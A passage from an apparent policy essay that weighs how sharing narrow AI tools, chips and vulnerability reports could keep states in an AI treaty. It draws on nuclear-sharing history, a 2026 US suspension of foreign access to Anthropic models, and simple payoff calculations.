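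Chips are more useful than network access because their owner can decide what to run, but that control also shortens breakout time. A leader could reduce this risk by supplying chips only to inspected sites with connections too slow for training. It could also withdraw its help over a few years by refusing to replace chips as they wore out.

A leading state can end a sharing programme, but it cannot take back the know-how it has taught. This carries little risk when doctors have learned to check a diagnostic tool's results, but engineers who have learned to train large models could help a secret project decades later.

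### Atoms for Peace and India's test

At the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civil nuclear technology. He wanted the nuclear powers to give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, spread research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and inspect it.

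Article IV of the NPT made sharing part of the treaty. It recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as a member keeps its promise not to acquire weapons. Members able to help must support the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The article doesn't distinguish between safe and dangerous technology, and some members have since claimed that it gives them a right to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material.

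American negotiators already knew that Atoms for Peace had helped spread the means to make nuclear weapons. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, they worried as much about the harm to future nuclear trade as about the threat to life. A leading state's AI companies would probably also press their government for permission to sell.

India had received its reactor long before the NPT existed. Canada agreed in the mid-1950s to supply it, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. The reactor started in 1960. Four years later India finished a plant at Trombay that could separate plutonium from the spent fuel, using a process the United States had made public in the 1950s.

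India exploded a device made with that plutonium on 18 May 1974. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its promise. India had never joined the NPT, so the test didn't violate that treaty. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned Indira Gandhi in 1971 that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian equipment to make an explosive. The threat didn't deter India, and Canada cut off cooperation after the test.

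The suppliers then tightened their rules. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, the test led the United States to begin forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, a club of exporters that agree on common limits. Within months of the test, the executive branch was seeking nuclear cooperation agreements with Israel and Egypt, which helped persuade Congress to pass much stricter conditions on nuclear exports in 1978. Those conditions led the United States to stop fuelling an American-built power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, but France began supplying the fuel instead in the early 1980s.

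The Indian case suggests that a cut-off is a weak penalty if the recipient already has what it needs, or can find another supplier. Canada couldn't take back the plutonium. An AI leader likewise couldn't take back the weights of a general model once it had shared them, but it could switch off a model on its own servers. Even then, the recipient might turn to another country's models, particularly the open ones that Chinese companies publish.

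### Whether civil help spread nuclear weapons

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analyses more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. It finds that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Brief case studies of India and Pakistan support the statistical result.

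Fuhrmann considers some harmless-looking types of help dangerous, such as training scientists and supplying research reactors. He concludes that no civil nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". A likely reason is that a country with a reactor and trained staff can expect to build a bomb sooner and at lower cost. A government that feels threatened may be more likely to take that opportunity than one with no enemies.

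Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, which is more widely available than help from individual countries. They found that states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The programme also funds cancer treatment and crop research, which are of little use for building a bomb. An AI treaty could make a similar distinction by sharing medical tools freely and restricting anything that helps people train general models.

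*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to Fuhrmann's result in the same journal. The hardest problem for any such study is that governments that secretly want a bomb have an extra reason to ask for reactors. Suppose ten of a hundred states want a bomb, and all ten request and receive help, along with 30 of the other 90. If five of the ten later start weapons programmes, then 5 of the 40 recipients have a programme and none of the 60 other states does. Assistance would appear to cause weapons programmes even if it had changed no government's plans.

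The way suppliers choose whom to help adds to this problem. In separate work on why countries provide nuclear help, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favoured allies, enemies of their enemies and, if the suppliers were democracies, other democracies. A state that shares an enemy with its supplier may want a bomb because of that enemy. Statistical methods can allow for recorded wars and disputes, but not for ambitions that a government kept secret.

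Hymans (2011) uses Yugoslavia under Tito as a case study to argue that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. For example, scientists who train abroad and make foreign contacts may find it easier to leave, and a weapons programme then loses some of its best people. The same could happen in AI, where companies in the leading state pay much higher salaries. Emigration would do less to slow a country that already had many engineers.

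These studies compare states that received more or less help, but they don't show how many governments accepted inspections because the NPT offered it. A treaty's drafters need to know this because an offer of help could make each recipient somewhat more capable of cheating and still reduce the number of weapons programmes, if it brought enough states under inspection.

Fuhrmann's finding is still a good reason for caution, because the pattern holds for two different sources of nuclear help and the Indian case shows how it can happen. His finding that threats strengthen the effect is also a problem for a tool-only treaty, because the near-peer that most needs a reason to stay is also the state most likely to see the leader as a threat.

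### Supplying fuel without the fuel plant

Nuclear suppliers have tried to reduce the risk that shared technology is used for weapons by selling fuel to countries that agree not to make their own. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes a revival of such proposals, including fuel guarantees and stricter American cooperation agreements. The reasoning is that a country with an enrichment plant could use it to make bomb material, while one that buys reactor fuel depends on regular deliveries. For AI, the equivalent would be to share a model's outputs, or revocable access to it, while withholding the weights and training methods.

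The results have been mixed. The United Arab Emirates promised in a 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium, and went on to run a large nuclear power station. Iran refused to depend on foreign fuel. It had bought a stake in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s but received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution, and it has cited this as a reason to build its own enrichment plants. Iran may also have wanted the option of a weapon, so its complaint about the French plant may have been partly an excuse, though a believable one.

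The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members that lose their supply for political reasons. A country can draw on it only if inspectors have found no sign that the country diverted material to weapons. An AI treaty could similarly store copies of permitted tools with a neutral body, which would run them for a compliant state if the leading state cut it off. The leading state would have to trust the neutral body to protect its models from theft.

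### Existing proposals for AI

Scher and colleagues propose offering security, as well as access to AI infrastructure, to countries that join their agreement, and using economic sanctions if that isn't enough. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. China would be one of the countries making the offer, so the plan gives little insight into what would keep China itself from cheating.

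In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed a broader offer. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries, and would share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported it. He compared this sharing to Atoms for Peace. The adversaries would eventually be so isolated that they would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the benefits.

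That plan does address a near-peer, but it isn't a tool-only treaty, because the coalition would continue to build the most powerful systems. China would have to give up its own effort and rely on a militarily superior rival to keep sharing. The commitment problem would be severe, since each year the coalition would have less reason to keep its promise. China would find the same offer easier to accept if both sides had given up general agents.

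Other writers pay more attention to countries far from the frontier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to attract them with AI resources and technology. According to the review, Claire Dennis and others, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggest that sharing could also appeal to leading states that want more of the world market. An offer made out of commercial interest might last longer than one made out of generosity, because a government that ended it would hurt its own companies. For the same reason, the leader might also share whatever sells best, including general coding models.

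The review also covers a plan by Robert Trager and others to certify countries that meet international standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so a state that stayed outside would lose access to a large market. Several other proposals would pool money and researchers in a joint laboratory. One of them, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would conflict with a tool-only treaty if it built what the treaty banned. A laboratory that worked only on diseases or crops would avoid that conflict, though its researchers would still learn from one another.

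### Why security tools are the hardest to share

Security tools would do the most to reassure a lagging state, but the leader has the strongest reason to withhold them because they help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic has restricted such tools even at home. According to NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026), the company had limited its Mythos models to about 200 organisations, including the US government. It released the related Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. A leader that withholds a tool from most of its own companies is unlikely to share it with a rival government.

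The leading state could share the tool's results instead. Suppose its model finds a thousand flaws in an operating system that both countries use. If the leader reports all of them to the developer, the repairs protect the lagging state too, and the leader can no longer use those flaws in an attack. This would directly reduce the threat in premise 1, which free medicine can't do. The lagging state would still have to install the repairs quickly, because attackers can use a published repair to find the old flaw.

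The leader might report 990 flaws and keep the other ten for its intelligence agencies. The lagging state could detect this only by finding the missing flaws itself. It would also be reluctant to send the leader its own military software for testing. A lagging state with good security tools could check part of the leader's work, so the arrangement would suit a near-peer better than a country with no such tools.

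### The American cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could end foreign access to an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order cited national security but gave no details.

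Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check every user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Indian companies had gained early access to Mythos only days before. The US National Security Agency reportedly lost access too.

The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company had a commercial interest in the dispute, and officials had not published their evidence.

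Ghaffary and Eastland (2026), in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the dispute ended after Anthropic promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. The Commerce Department eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration approved.

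Earlier American export controls mostly covered chips and the tools that power AI, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The June order limited foreign use of a finished model, which is what a tool-sharing deal would offer lagging states. It also made no exception for allies, and if Washington would cut off Germany and Japan without notice, a rival would have to expect the same.

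Many Europeans reacted by calling for their own models. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe urged Europe to avoid "vassalisation", according to 24 Chasa's *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a Politico report. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the European Commission acknowledged in its action plan of 7 July that opaque decisions often determine who can use frontier AI.

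Researchers disagree about the remedy. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe needs to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could compete with Mythos or Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment, backed by credible trade threats in case the supplier broke them. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity it would need to build its own models.

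Under a tool-only treaty, Rieck's response could look like hedging, because a large model industry would shorten a country's breakout time whatever its government intended. Unreliable sharing could therefore lead states to build some of the capacity that the bargain was supposed to make unnecessary.

The earlier example shows how little doubt it takes to spoil an offer. Let *s* be the chance that the leader permanently cuts off a state that has complied. The value of staying is then

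V = 0.15 + 0.05(1 − s) − 0.2s

The last term appears because a dependent state suffers the same harm whether or not it deserved the cut-off. Staying is better than defecting only if *s* is below about 2%. If *s* is above 20%, the state would be better off refusing the tools. If access were worth 0.10 instead of 0.05, the state would stay as long as *s* was below about 19%. More valuable access can therefore keep a state in the treaty despite much more distrust.

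The June cut-off was milder than the one in this example, since it lasted less than three weeks and left older models running. It also inconvenienced American users, which gave Washington a reason to end it. A service built for one foreign country would lack that protection, because the leading state could switch it off without disrupting anyone at home.

Treaty rules could make an undeserved loss of access to the shared tools less likely. They might require the leader to give six months' notice of any suspension that isn't a response to cheating, and to keep the previous version running if it withdraws a model for safety reasons. Notice shouldn't apply to confirmed cheating, because a state six months from finishing a general agent would no longer need the tools by the time it lost them. A treaty body would therefore have to decide quickly whether a state had cheated, and a near-peer could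 veto the decision if it had to be unanimous.

### A package for a near-peer

China already has strong models, so it would gain less from access to American ones than from more computing power and protection from cyberattacks. In this hypothetical package, the United States would let China buy better chips for inspected data centres that could run tools but were poorly suited to training. The two countries would report flaws in software they both used. They would also exchange services, such as American drug-design tools for Chinese industrial software, and either could suspend its services if the other stopped providing its own. Neither would share the weights of general models or methods for training them.

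Suppose the package adds 0.06 to V, and dependence on it lowers C from −0.2 to −0.25. Suppose also that the chips raise p from 0.40 to 0.42, and that inspectors at the new data centres raise the chance of stopping a secret project from 10% to 15%.

| Version of the package | Value of defecting | Value of staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.199 | 0.21 | Complies |
| Without the added inspections | 0.225 | 0.21 | Defects |
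| With chips that raise p to 0.45 | 0.222 | 0.21 | Defects |

The margin is narrow in every row, and different assumptions could reverse any of the results. Still, the example shows why a leader shouldn't offer chips to a near-peer without inspections. It also suggests that drafters should look closely at how fast the connections between the chips could be.

Both governments would find the package hard to accept. American officials would have to relax export controls they believe protect their lead. Chinese officials would have to admit inspectors and trust that the United States had reported the flaws it found. Exchanging services would help because each country would immediately lose something if it cut the other off.

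### A package for a middle power

A middle power with money and electricity but no frontier laboratory would gain little from its own secret project. If it had only a 10% chance of restoring parity and others had a 40% chance of stopping it, defecting would be worth about −0.09, with the other values unchanged. The treaty's members would mainly want to persuade it to join and to refuse to host another country's project.

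A lagging state could receive medical, farming and logistics tools over a network from both American and Chinese suppliers. If each supplier had a 20% chance of cutting it off for reasons unrelated to cheating, and the two decided independently, it would have only a 4% chance of losing both. If it did cheat, both would probably cut it off at once. The package could also include help repairing its power grid's software, and copies of older narrow models that it could run on its own machines.

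Suppose staying outside is worth 0.12 to this state, partly because it could charge another country for hosting a project. Joining without help is worth 0.08, and the package adds 0.08 for as long as it lasts. If the state expects a 50% chance of losing the package, joining is worth 0.12, no better than staying out. If the local copies would still be worth 0.03 after a cut-off, joining is worth 0.135.

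Suppliers can't take back the local copies, but a narrow model for reading X-rays or forecasting harvests would do very little to help a state build a general agent. Local copies would also weaken the suppliers' threat of a cut-off, since a state that has them would suffer less from one. That seems acceptable when the state is a middle power, which would have little to gain from cheating.
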